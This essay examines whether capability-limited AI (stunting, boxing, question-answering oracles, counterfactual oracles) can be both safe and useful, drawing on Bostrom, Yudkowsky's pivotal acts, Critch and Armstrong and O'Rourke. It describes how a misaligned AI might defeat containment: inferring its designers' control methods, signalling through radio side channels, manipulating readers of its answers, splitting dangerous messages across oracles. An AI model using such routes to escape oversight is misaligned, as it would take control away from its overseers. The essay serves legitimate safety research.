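# Whether an AI can be limited enough to be safe and still be useful enough to matter

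## The 2014 worry about limiting an AI's abilities

Capability control is the attempt to make an AI system safe by limiting what it can do, whatever its goals. One form limits the system's intellectual abilities by running it on slow hardware or giving it little memory or information. Nick Bostrom called this stunting in *Superintelligence* (2014), and pointed out that a very weak AI is safe but does little useful work, while a strong one may be both useful and dangerous. It is an open question whether some level or mix of abilities is enough for work that matters but too little to cause a catastrophe.

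### The control problem

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was writing about superintelligence, an AI whose general intelligence far exceeds that of any human. He thought such a system might arrive quickly once an AI became good at AI design, because it could repeatedly improve itself, a process he called an intelligence explosion. If the resulting system was misaligned (if its goals differed from those its developers intended), he thought it would stop the developers from replacing it or changing its goals. The control problem is how the project's sponsors can make sure that the result serves their ends.

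Economists have long studied a milder version of this problem, in which one person hires another to act on their behalf. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2014, gives the example of a buyer who pays someone to look at houses but cannot tell how many that person viewed. The person hired mostly wants the fee. Background checks and audits help when that person is human, but Bostrom argues that a superintelligence needs new techniques. Good behaviour in the past is also a poor reason to trust an AI capable of strategic planning, because it has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it will do later. The safeguards therefore have to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

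Bostrom sorts the possible safeguards into two families. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Developers might write down rules for it, give it deliberately modest goals, or have it work out what people would want after long reflection. Capability control limits what the system can do, and he describes four kinds. Boxing cuts the system off from the world except for a few approved channels. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Tripwires are automatic tests that shut the system down when they detect something suspicious. Only stunting makes the system itself less capable, although Danaher noticed that one form of it, restricting the information the system receives, overlaps with boxing.

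Stunting is attractive partly because it does not depend on the system having good goals. A developer who cannot tell whether a system has good motives or is only pretending to could still, in principle, make the system too weak for the difference to matter.

### What Bostrom wrote about stunting

Bostrom writes that an AI stunted too much is "just another piece of dumb software," while one stunted too little may be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent and then take over the world.

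Both halves of this are more specific than they look. He is worried about self-improvement, so an AI that could overpower nobody today would still be insufficiently stunted if it could raise its own abilities tomorrow. He also measures usefulness against an enormous task. He grants that a radically stunted AI is safe, but objects that it leaves the intelligence explosion just as possible as before, and that some other system would set it off instead, perhaps a little later. That objection doesn't apply if the AI is only meant to do a narrower job, such as planning routes well.

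Bostrom says little about slow hardware and small memories, which limit an AI in different ways. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) points out in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his critical review of the book, that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower machine can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. Davis was arguing that faster hardware would not turn a human-level AI into a superintelligence, but the same reasoning means that slower hardware would not take any ability away from a dangerous AI. It would give the people watching more time to notice and react, but they would also have to wait longer for useful work. A shortage of memory is a stricter limit, because a machine cannot solve some problems if it cannot hold enough of them at once.

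Most of the passage concerns information. Bostrom doubts that a superintelligence would be harmless just because it had no sensors and its memory held only facts about petroleum engineering or peptide chemistry (peptides are short chains of the building blocks of proteins). Facts can't be neatly separated by topic, because almost any fact can be relevant to any question for a reasoner with the right background. Data also contains clues about how it was produced. A sharp enough reader might study what a peptide database includes and leaves out, and work out the state of human science, the instruments chemists use, the technology used to make those instruments, and something about the brains and societies of the people who thought the studies worth doing. Even without a database, the system could examine its own source code and circuitry to learn about its designers' choices. In the most extreme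 case, Bostrom imagines it reasoning from possible laws of physics to the planets, life and societies they would produce, and then to the control methods those societies would try and how to defeat them.

Bostrom hedges nearly every step of this argument with "might" or "perhaps", and it applies only to a system that already has superhuman general intelligence. It doesn't cover what a merely competent reasoner could extract from a narrow dataset, which is the case that matters for developers who now filter hazardous material out of their models' training data. There is also a limit at any level of intelligence: if two different worlds would have produced exactly the same table of peptides, no reasoner could tell from the table alone which one is real. It could favour the simpler world, as Bostrom suggests, but that would be a guess. Still, Bostrom concludes only that it would be imprudent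 to rely on information deprivation as the *main* check on a superintelligence, which seems right.

Bostrom also sees some use for stunting. He thinks that limits on hardware, or on the growth of particular mental faculties, could serve as auxiliary measures during development by slowing the rate at which an intermediate system gains ability and letting developers run tests at several levels well short of superintelligence. *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning from a university seminar, presents chapter 9 as concluding that only motivation selection stands a chance of averting a takeover, which is a stronger claim than the chapter makes. Bostrom ends the chapter by recommending that people look for combinations of methods, and he says that even a fairly insecure method may be worth adding if it does not interfere with the others.

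### Two thresholds and a window

Bostrom's version of the dilemma describes an AI limited too little to be safe and one limited too much to be useful, but it doesn't cover the range in between. Many things are bad at both extremes and fine in the middle. Danaher adds only that getting the balance right "could be pretty tricky". The dispute is easier to see if we pretend for now that capability is a single quantity, *c*, and mark two points on it.

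- The usefulness threshold, *u*, is the lowest capability at which a system can do the work for which people want it.
- The danger threshold, *d*, is the lowest capability at which a system with bad goals could cause a catastrophe despite the precautions in place.

A system is both useful and safe when *u* ≤ *c* < *d*. This range, the window, exists only if *u* is lower than *d*. The dilemma has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, *d* is no higher than *u*, so there is no window, and every system able to do the work is also able to do the damage. In the weak version, the window exists but is so narrow, or so hard to identify, that developers cannot count on building a system within it. The two versions need separate replies. A convincing example of a useful and harmless system answers the strong version for that task, but it does not show that developers could recognise such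 a system before building it.

Both thresholds can vary, and the usefulness threshold depends on the job. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a question-answering system with superhuman ability in a tiny domain, and calculators are useful at a level of ability far below anything dangerous. The strong version of the worry becomes plausible only for very demanding work. The usual example is a pivotal act, an action that removes, for a long time, the danger that someone else will build a catastrophic AI.

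The danger threshold, *d*, depends on precautions. Davis proposes having conventional, well-understood programs run the power grid and the nuclear arsenal, and putting an off switch inside the machine where the AI cannot reach it. If these precautions work, an AI needs more capability to do catastrophic damage, so *d* goes up. Bostrom doubts that such measures would hold against a superintelligence, but the systems in the window are by definition weaker than that. Precautions can also raise the usefulness threshold, *u*. To give its users the same benefit, an AI that may answer only yes or no has to be better at its subject than one that can explain itself. A totally isolated AI has no effect on the outside world, and Bostrom calls such a system "rather useless". A precaution widens the window only if it raises *d* by more than it raises *u*.

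An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal, can shape the future only as far as others with conflicting goals let it, so Bostrom says its capability relative to theirs is what counts. In the autumn of 2014 the researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on his book. In her notes on chapter 6, *Superintelligence 8*, she explains that Bostrom's "superpowers" are super only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a very high standard. In the discussion below her notes, one participant worried about an AI that only traded shares, but did it so well that it came to own a large part of the world's assets. Another replied that the world would sooner close its stock markets and go back to signing paper on the trading floor. The second participant may be right, provided that people notice in time and can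 agree to act. Whether the trading system is above the danger threshold therefore depends at least as much on regulators as on the system itself.

Strong rivals can also raise the level of ability an AI needs to be useful. If its job is to protect people from other AI systems, it has to be more capable when those systems are more capable.

### Many abilities instead of one

Capability is not really a single quantity. Davis complained that much of Bostrom's argument depends on treating intelligence as one-dimensional. Without that assumption, Davis argued, important parts of the argument become much weaker, especially the expectation of a rapid climb from human to superhuman level. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), another critique of the book, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence and can therefore combine its different facets into worst cases.

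These complaints are fair to some chapters but less fair to chapter 6, where Bostrom rejects a single score. He says that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be a bundle of tricks for passing intelligence tests. He prefers to list tasks that would matter in a struggle for power and ask which of them a system is good at: improving intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, and earning money. He calls a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses its "capability profile". Even people who fear superintelligence often expect uneven profiles. *The Problem*, a later essay that argues superintelligence is a grave danger, predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills.

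The strong version of the dilemma has to claim that every capability profile good enough for the work would also let a misaligned system cause a catastrophe, so a single exception would refute it.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an AI has only two abilities, chemistry and persuasion, each scored from 0 to 10. Designing a certain drug takes chemistry 8 and persuasion 1. Causing a catastrophe takes chemistry 8 and persuasion 5, because the system must talk somebody into mixing the wrong vials. If both scores always rise together, the first useful system scores 8 on each and is already dangerous, so no system is both useful and safe. If developers can set the scores separately, they can build a useful and safe system with chemistry 8 and persuasion 2.

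The example resembles one in the book. Bostrom retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom DNA by email, and gets a gullible stranger to combine the deliveries into a primitive self-building machine. Bostrom remarks that only the protein work and the resulting nanotechnology require superhuman ability. Finding and fooling the stranger takes skills that ordinary swindlers have. So the dangerous set includes profiles that are superhuman in one respect and human-level in the others. Without the human-level skills, this particular plan fails. But a drug-design system might not need to persuade anyone, because its users already intend to make what it designs. My simple scores understate how hard it is to work out which abilities a catastrophe requires.

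In *Superintelligence 13*, her December 2014 reading group notes on chapter 9, Grace wrote that AIs will probably have many capabilities, each of which could be at a different level. She asked whether this would make it easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount.

One participant thought that the many dimensions of an AI's abilities made precise adjustment harder, and used drugs as an analogy. Stimulants speed up the whole brain, which has many specialised parts, and people who take them often end up motivated to do the wrong things. Tranquillisers slow everything down together and work reliably. The participant concluded that developers should leave the separate faculties alone and slow the communication between all of them. Another participant thought that many dimensions made the task easier, because developers could exclude whole subjects, such as weapons, genetics, chip design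 and programming languages, without having to fine-tune anything. This participant expected the resulting AI to be of limited use but to make an excellent service robot. A third objected that understanding structure, such as the structure of a program, is probably integral to general intelligence, so an AI that had never seen code might reinvent the essentials of programming in its own memory.

None of this is evidence about real AI systems, and the analogy with drugs is weak, because drugs are crude instruments and software need not be. But the exchange shows that Grace's question has two answers. Separate abilities cannot make a safe and useful profile less likely to exist, since developers who can set each ability independently could still raise them all together. Separate abilities can easily make such a profile harder to find and build, though, because there are more abilities to measure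 and more combinations to worry about, and some abilities may be inseparable.

A single scale of ability also hides the fact that some abilities can produce others. Bostrom argues that a system good enough at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked, and that a system good at strategy might manoeuvre its programmers into upgrading it. A system that starts without a dangerous mix of abilities must therefore also remain without one while it runs. Whether it does depends on what it can acquire and on whether, like many imagined agents, it would seek more resources than its developers gave it. Bostrom leaves open whether a system could have some of his six superpowers and go for long without the rest. He thinks this is conceivable for a specialised engineering AI, but notes that good engineering may require wide knowledge, if only to understand users' requests and cope with unexpected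 faults.

### What a restrained AI would buy

Even if developers find a safe profile, it might not help much. Grace wrote in *Superintelligence 13* that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that the restrained AI will fall behind an unrestrained one as soon as somebody else is less careful. She compared these methods to slowing down AI research, which helps for a while if people use the time to look for something better. A participant who wrote as a political scientist complained that the discussion was full of the word "we", when states compete, as do security agencies within one state, and some of them will take fewer precautions than others.

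Grace then wondered whether she had been too pessimistic. A controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its developers' goals, or it might at least help people reach a more stable situation. She mentioned a scheme by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for getting an unfriendly AI to solve certain kinds of problems safely.

Her second thought requires much more of the AI than her first. If stunting the AI achieved only a delay, not building it would achieve nearly as much. To leave the world more stable, the restrained system has to make the next, less careful project less dangerous in the time available. It might help find a control method cheap enough for rivals to adopt, or a way to check what they are building. These jobs differ a good deal in difficulty, so how useful the AI must be depends on which job it has to do.

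## How useful is useful enough

Much of the disagreement about limited AI arises because people have different jobs in mind for the AI, and so set the usefulness threshold, *u*, at different levels.

### Three bars

A system clears what we can call the ordinary bar if people would pay for its work or learn something from it. It clears the safety bar if it gives real help in making later, stronger AI systems safe. It clears the pivotal bar if somebody can use it to carry out a pivotal act that ends the danger from other developers.

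Plenty of harmless software is useful in the ordinary sense, including any decent route planner. AI systems also do much harder intellectual work. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a forum post by an academic mathematician, reports that amateurs now get language models to prove theorems that would once have made a mathematician's career. A commenter replied that the biggest results still come from strong professionals. These models are general systems, so their success doesn't show whether an equally useful system could be harmless.

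Some people think a limited AI is useful enough if it is worth having. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, predicts enormous value from narrow systems and from passive "oracles", which only answer questions. But it also argues that people must not build anything much stronger. If laws and treaties hold back the dangerous systems, the limited ones don't have to meet a higher standard of usefulness.

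The safety bar is higher. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes it with a simple model in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build safely. Things go well as long as the frontier stays inside the range. An AI could help by extending the range, for instance by researching how to control its successors' motives. It could also help people measure risks or monitor an agreement to pause development. Carlsmith also considers a narrow scientific AI that helps people run detailed copies of human brains on computers, which could then do the research. The safety bar therefore covers a range of values of *u*.

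### Why Yudkowsky asks for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky argues for the pivotal bar on the grounds that other developers will catch up. He estimates that once one group can build an AI that would destroy the world if somebody turned its capability up far enough, others will be able to do the same within three months to two years. If the first group makes its own system safe and uses it to cure diseases, the other groups carry on, and one of them destroys the world. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky says that using a powerful AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, would stop the next company, while having a chatbot improve public debate on social media would be "cool" but would not stop anybody.

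Suppose, using invented numbers, that eleven projects will each build a powerful system, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all eleven go well is about 9 percent. If one project makes its own system perfectly safe and leaves the rest alone, the chance rises to about 11 percent. So Yudkowsky is nearly right that a safe system changes nothing, provided that there are many other projects, each is very risky, and the safe one has no effect on them.

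The term "pivotal act" also has a wider definition. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post objecting to loose use of the term, notes that Yudkowsky first defined it on Arbital, a website for explaining ideas in AI alignment, to cover actions that "make a large positive difference a billion years later". One of his examples is an AI that builds a device for scanning human brains, which people then use to run fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to make AI safe, but they would no longer have to race anyone. On this definition, enough help with safety research counts as pivotal, so the upper end of the safety bar overlaps with the pivotal bar.

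Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it. He expects anyone with a favourite project to argue that it contributes indirectly to safety, as one could argue that Google Maps does by helping AI researchers drive to work. Even raising the chance of a good future from 50 to 51 percent doesn't qualify, though he considers it highly desirable, because the situation afterwards is much the same.

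Anyone who proposes a limited AI as the answer must therefore name a task that would take the world out of danger, and show that an AI able to do that task and little else would be much safer to build than a general one. Ideally, the AI would be containable, meaning that its developers can foresee every kind of thing it might do. It is easy to meet the requirement of safety or the requirement of usefulness alone. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is safe, and an AI that could invent and build molecular machines could probably stop rival projects. Yudkowsky at first treated meeting both requirements as an open problem, and later argued that no weak pivotal act exists.

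### The provability oracle

An imagined conversation between Alice and Bob shows why it is hard to find an AI that is both safe and useful. Alice wants to make an AI safe by letting it only answer questions. Bob assumes the developers have got its goals wrong, and keeps finding ways it could still do harm. Alice responds by adding one restriction after another.

1. The machine answers questions and does nothing else. It cannot build weapons, but it cannot stop a rival project either, so people have to act on its answers. If they ask it to design an AI that acts in the world, and then build that AI, they have gained no safety.
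2. Alice puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link. This keeps it away from tools and costs little usefulness. Bob worries that it could shape stray radio waves by controlling the currents in its own circuits.
3. The machine runs inside three nested simulations and learns nothing about its real hardware. It would then have great difficulty working out how its calculations affect a radio wave. It also becomes useless for questions about its own hardware.
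4. Alice withholds all information about people, to make it harder for the machine to manipulate whoever reads its answers. It can no longer give much advice on human affairs. Bob thinks it could still infer a lot about people from its own code, as Bostrom did.
5. The machine may send only a few bits (yes-or-no choices), and only at a fixed time. This leaves no room for a persuasive speech or for signalling through delays, but explanations and designs go too. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger. Bob replies that the machine could pick the one more likely to lead to another hostile AI.
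6. The machine may only try to prove a theorem that people have chosen in advance. A simple program checks the proof and prints 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then thermite destroys the proof.

The last device is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Bob agrees that it might well be safe but calls it useless. Alice says it could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob, who speaks as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, answers that it would put his own field perhaps a month ahead, because its researchers spend most of their time thinking up theorems and seldom get stuck on proving them. When Alice offers to let the machine suggest theorems, Bob says this would give it a rich channel for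 influencing the design of future AI.

Bob trusts only the sixth machine because people can check its work. The length of the answer doesn't explain the difference, since the fifth machine can also give one-bit answers. A hostile machine can recommend the worse policy, but it can't get a sound checker to print 1 for a theorem that has no proof. It can still produce a misleading 0 by withholding a proof it has found. Users can partly protect themselves by also asking about the theorem's negation and treating two 0s as no answer.

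Bob also underestimates what people could do with many such answers. Suppose they want the smallest prime factor of a 2,048-bit number, a common size in encryption. They ask whether it lies in the lower half of the possible range, then halve the range and ask again. After at most 1,024 rounds they have the factor. The machine could refuse to help, but it could not lead them to a wrong factor. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) proposed a more ambitious scheme for extracting whole proofs from a hostile AI, but he later added a note that the scheme does not work.

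Codebreaking would be very valuable, but it is hard to see how it would stop other developers. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022) tries to find a way, using a stronger machine whose users keep the proofs. Yudkowsky had said in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that he would switch to this line of work at once if printing a proof could save the world, since a superhuman theorem prover might not need to be an agent. The paper proposes using the machine to earn more than $100 billion in fields such as finance and materials science. The money would pay for a private intelligence agency that would look for dangerous AI research, with help from the machine's codebreaking, and then build international support for a ban.

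A commenter objected that the proposal is two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it, and that a billionaire or a government could fund the second without any AI. The author agreed. He also admitted that he had thought much less about how to stop the research than about the earlier steps, although stopping it is what would make the plan pivotal. In his version, people stop the research through diplomacy.

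Four years later, AI systems prove far harder theorems, but nobody in the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* names a decisive use for them. Several participants doubt that better theorem proving would help much with alignment. One says that many of alignment's open problems are either too hard or too ill-defined, and that somebody has to turn them into precise questions before a proof would mean anything. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, one speaker similarly asks whether a tool really accelerates research if it finds a lemma quickly but doesn't help anyone have a good idea. Newer models may get past that limit, but the provability oracle can't, however strong it becomes, because its users have to supply the theorem.

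It still seems that nobody has named a decisive use for the provability oracle. This is weak evidence that no such use exists, because few people have looked. It is even weaker evidence that other limited machines lack one, because the oracle is an extreme case.

### Answers that nobody reads

Alice makes her machine safe by limiting its output. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design that puts no limit on how much the machine can say but ensures it gains nothing from manipulating its readers.

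In the worst case, at least one of the answers an AI could give would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. One remedy is to switch the AI off before anyone reads its answer, so that manipulating people cannot earn it a reward. But then accuracy doesn't earn it a reward either, so the answer is worthless.

The proposed solution, the counterfactual oracle, restores the machine's incentive to be accurate. With some small probability, nobody sees the machine's answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the machine according to how close the answer came. The rest of the time, the machine shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer only afterwards. If the machine can't predict which will happen, its best policy is to give the answer that would score highest if nobody saw it.

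In symbols, let *F* be the quantity people ask about, such as a share price in three months, and let *o* be the machine's answer. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a score that is highest on average when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is a common choice. If the price will be 10 or 20 with equal probability, answering 15 gives an average score of −25, while answering 10 gives −50. Because *I* is zero whenever people read the answer, the machine aims for the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads it. A manipulative answer has no effect in that world.

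Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed base profit if the prediction stayed hidden. If the prediction became public, the company earned 70 percent of its base profit plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. A company with a base profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. A network rewarded for accurate public predictions would do better to predict 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that prediction would make it true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The experiment shows that the counterfactual design avoids self-fulfilling prophecies, but it can't show that the design would contain a clever machine, because the network had no chance to escape.

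The design also restricts what people can ask. An automatic system has to be able to score the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is pointless unless doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. People must not put the same question to a second oracle after a hidden answer, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second's answer. The oracle also describes only what would happen if nobody read its answer. This works well for warnings, because people want to prevent a predicted disaster. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how a plan will turn out if they adopt it on the oracle's advice.

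Hiding some answers also wastes them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning, so real users would always see the system's answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is for questions with a short list of possible answers. It can choose only from a list that people believe to be safe, and it is designed to maximize only the reward for its current answer. For example, it could choose which of many research projects to fund. People would fund its choice and another project picked at random, then reward it according to how much better its choice turned out. This could help with safety research, but splitting a long answer between oracles is risky. If people trust messages of up to five bits but need ten, two oracles could each send half of a dangerous message,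 unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

Both designs could clear the ordinary bar, and with good questions perhaps the safety bar as well. But they don't really answer Bob, who assumes the developers failed to give the machine the goals they wanted. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it pursues exactly the reward they describe. A machine that cared about what happens after it shuts down would have a reason to manipulate its readers again. So these oracles are only partly limited in ability, and much of their safety depends on whether the developers succeed in shaping their goals.

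A good oracle also wouldn't stop anyone else from building something worse. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that building one oracle would be evidence that others can exist. It adds that access to an oracle is a powerful resource, which raises the question of who gets to use it.

### Whether one act has to do everything

Critch accepts that the world may need to change course sharply, but denies that a single group or a single AI has to bring this about. He calls the desired result a pivotal outcome, and the combined work of many states and companies to reach it a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the internet far more secure and includes a network of devices that disable any hardware running rogue AI agents. One company might design the devices while various governments install them. If he is right, an AI could be useful by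 making some of these jobs easier, even if it could not do all of them, so *u* is lower.

In an earlier post, Critch criticized the reasoning that leads people to plan a unilateral act. He agrees that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that one careless project would be enough, but he disputes that the first careful group must therefore use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Well before it could do that, the group will probably have built other surprising systems. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible, and they can then help bring in regulation.

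He also thinks that planning such an act does harm in itself. A company that intends to destroy other people's chips frightens its rivals, who then hurry and take more risks. It has to hire people who are willing to do that, and its managers have to worry that one of those people will steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company. These are good reasons not to aim for a unilateral act, but they don't show that a weaker AI would be enough.

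Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's immune system sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused. Another participant, who had worked on secure hardware, described how to build such a monitor so that an attacker could control very little, but conceded that it could fail without being hacked if it didn't recognise a rogue AI. Yudkowsky is right that Critch's proposal needs more detail, but so does his own example, because it specifies the result without explaining how to get an AI to burn every GPU safely.

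Rob Bensinger, who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that the world will need a pivotal act should want people to have thought about it beforehand. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer", because a careful project that refuses to act is less likely to cause a disaster itself but may make a disaster caused by somebody else more likely. He gave pivotal processes a 2 to 5 percent chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved. A commenter on the other side gave about the same figure for pivotal acts as people usually imagine them. Neither had data, and their disagreement comes mostly from different expectations about how suddenly AI will become dangerous and how much ordinary politics can achieve in time.

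Carlsmith objects to the pivotal bar for another reason. He thinks talk of pivotal acts often assumes that doom is the default outcome, which he doesn't take for granted, and that looking for one discrete act can mislead people about what kind of improvement they need. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make AI safe, so he wants people to raise society's general competence at the problem wherever they can do so most effectively. If the problem turns out to be moderately hard, many small improvements could add up to success. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* similarly says that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. One can also take Yudkowsky's worry about other developers seriously without adopting his bar. Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* treats as a central problem the risk that somebody deploys a dangerous system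 after safe ones become possible, but says that pivotal acts are not his preferred framing.

Suppose a limited AI helps researchers find a safety method so easy to use that all eleven imaginary projects adopt it, and each project's risk falls from 20 to 10 percent. The chance that all eleven go well rises from about 9 percent to 31 percent. If further improvements cut each project's risk to 2 percent, that chance rises to about 80 percent. None of these small improvements is a pivotal act in the narrow sense, but together they raise the chance far more than making one project perfectly safe would if no other project copied it.

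Yudkowsky's side has a good reply, which is that there could be more than eleven projects. With a hundred projects at 2 percent each, the chance that all of them go well is only about 13 percent. Small improvements are enough only if they eventually bring the risk per project close to zero, or give people time to agree to stop. They also have to reach the least careful developers, who are the least likely to adopt them. Carlsmith acknowledges a related difficulty with his hopes for AI-assisted agreements. Governments could in principle pause AI development now, and if they mainly lack the political will, it isn't clear how much an AI's work would add.

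## The argument that decisive tasks require dangerous generality

Yudkowsky thinks a weak pivotal act would have to be easy enough for an AI too weak to be dangerous, yet too hard for people to do by themselves, because otherwise they could do it now. He sees no reason why any act should meet both conditions, and he thinks this is why nobody has named an example.

An AI might be both limited enough to be safe and useful enough to matter, since even a calculator does sums that no person could and is harmless. To rule this out, Yudkowsky needs an argument about the kind of ability that decisive tasks require. He developed one in September 2021 while debating Ngo in two long online sessions moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI, and returned to it in 2022 in a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone.

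### Four premises

1. A task that would end the danger from other developers is beyond what people can do at present.
2. To do such a task, a system has to search through possible plans for one that brings about a particular outcome in the real world.
3. The abilities that make this search work are general. A system that has them for one very hard problem can also apply them to others, such as how to overpower people.
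4. A general planner with the wrong goals is dangerous.

If all four are true, any system that can do a decisive task can also cause a catastrophe. For such tasks, the usefulness threshold is at least as high as the danger threshold, so no level of capability is both high enough to be useful and low enough to be safe.

Neither man set the argument out as a list, and Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main point. He thinks it is possible in principle to build a brilliant planner with a blind spot exactly where its developers want one. Given a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he says, people could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He worries that developers won't learn how to do this in the short time before less careful projects catch up. His view is a little weaker than the strong version of the dilemma, because he allows that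 safe and useful capability profiles may exist but thinks ordinary training will produce a dangerous system first.

His comparison for premise 3 is a system trained to drive red cars. It will also be good at driving blue ones, because nearly everything it has learned applies to both. Its developers may be able to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but just leaving blue cars out of its training won't make it unable to drive them.

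The comparison assumes what Yudkowsky needs to prove. Red and blue cars differ only in their paint, and nobody knows whether designing a molecule and deceiving a person have nearly as much in common. His evidence comes mostly from human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains can also build nuclear power stations and design cars, though they have no special region for designing cars. He also points to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many fields, while Yudkowsky had expected more general systems. GPT-3 was more general than even Yudkowsky had argued AI would be.

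### Molecular machines that disable chips

Yudkowsky's standard example of a decisive task, or "pivotal act", is designing microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, and destroy the world's GPUs. He uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful a pivotal act has to be. He doesn't recommend it, and says he has another in mind that would be easier to carry out safely.

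Nobody today could design such machines, so the example satisfies premise 1. It also satisfies premise 2, because the machines would have to work in places the system designing them had never seen, so the design amounts to a plan for changing the real world. The system couldn't learn the job by trial and error, as a chess program does by playing millions of games, because a million failed releases would be far too expensive and people would notice. It would have to practise on cheaper and safer problems and then get an enormous, unfamiliar one right. Yudkowsky thinks that only general problem-solving ability would carry over that far. A system with that ability and the wrong goals can use it against its developers.

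A commenter under the dialogue asked why this should be harder to make safe than a self-driving car, since the tiny machines could follow simple rules about where to go and what materials to use to copy themselves. Someone replied that the danger comes from the AI that designs the machines. The commenter then suggested teaching that AI almost nothing but physics and chemistry, and testing its designs in simulations and sealed laboratories. I think this is a better answer to premise 3 than the first one, because an AI that designs molecules has no obvious need to understand its customers.

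Ngo raised a similar point by asking how designing these machines differs from predicting protein shapes, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 already did well. Yudkowsky agreed that a lot might depend on the answer. If the two jobs require the same kinds of thinking, a later AlphaFold could design the machines and be just as safe. He believes they don't, but he never listed the extra kinds of thinking that the design would require. He even described a narrow designer, built from a vast number of memorised patterns and unaware of the people around it, as one of the more plausible miracles to hope for.

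Ngo also proposed a different decisive task, having AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than molecular engineering, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. So he accepts that decisive tasks differ in how much dangerous knowledge they require, but claims that even the least dangerous one requires too much.

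### The plan, the search and the goals

Soares, summarising the debate afterwards, argued that a plan can be dangerous wherever it comes from, even from an AI that only prints its design and does nothing else. He imagined a plan for a company that makes its founder rich almost every time anyone follows it. To be that reliable, the plan must include instructions for dealing with whatever goes wrong, including finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weaknesses. Any plan that forces history towards a narrow outcome will need many such instructions, including ways to get around people who try to stop it halfway.

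Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from the search that finds the plan. He asked people to imagine a broken time machine that always produces whichever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, it will produce an output that kills them. Any search, however it works inside, will find the same output if it is good enough at finding ways to get paperclips.

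*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post by Raemon, explains the idea with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Many of the best plans start by acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, since a plan has to be very specific to respect everything people care about. This is true of the list before anyone chooses a plan or wants anything, so even a perfectly honest AI that returns a plan from near the top will probably return a harmful one.

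The risk that an approved plan is harmful depends on what proportion of the plans that would work are harmful. Suppose only one in a thousand working plans is harmless, and the AI picks among working plans at random. Human reviewers recognise every harmless plan but mistakenly approve 1 percent of the harmful ones. Out of 100,000 plans, they approve 100 harmless ones and about 1,000 harmful ones, so about ten of every eleven approved plans are harmful. If half of all working plans were harmless, only about 1 percent of the approved plans would be harmful.

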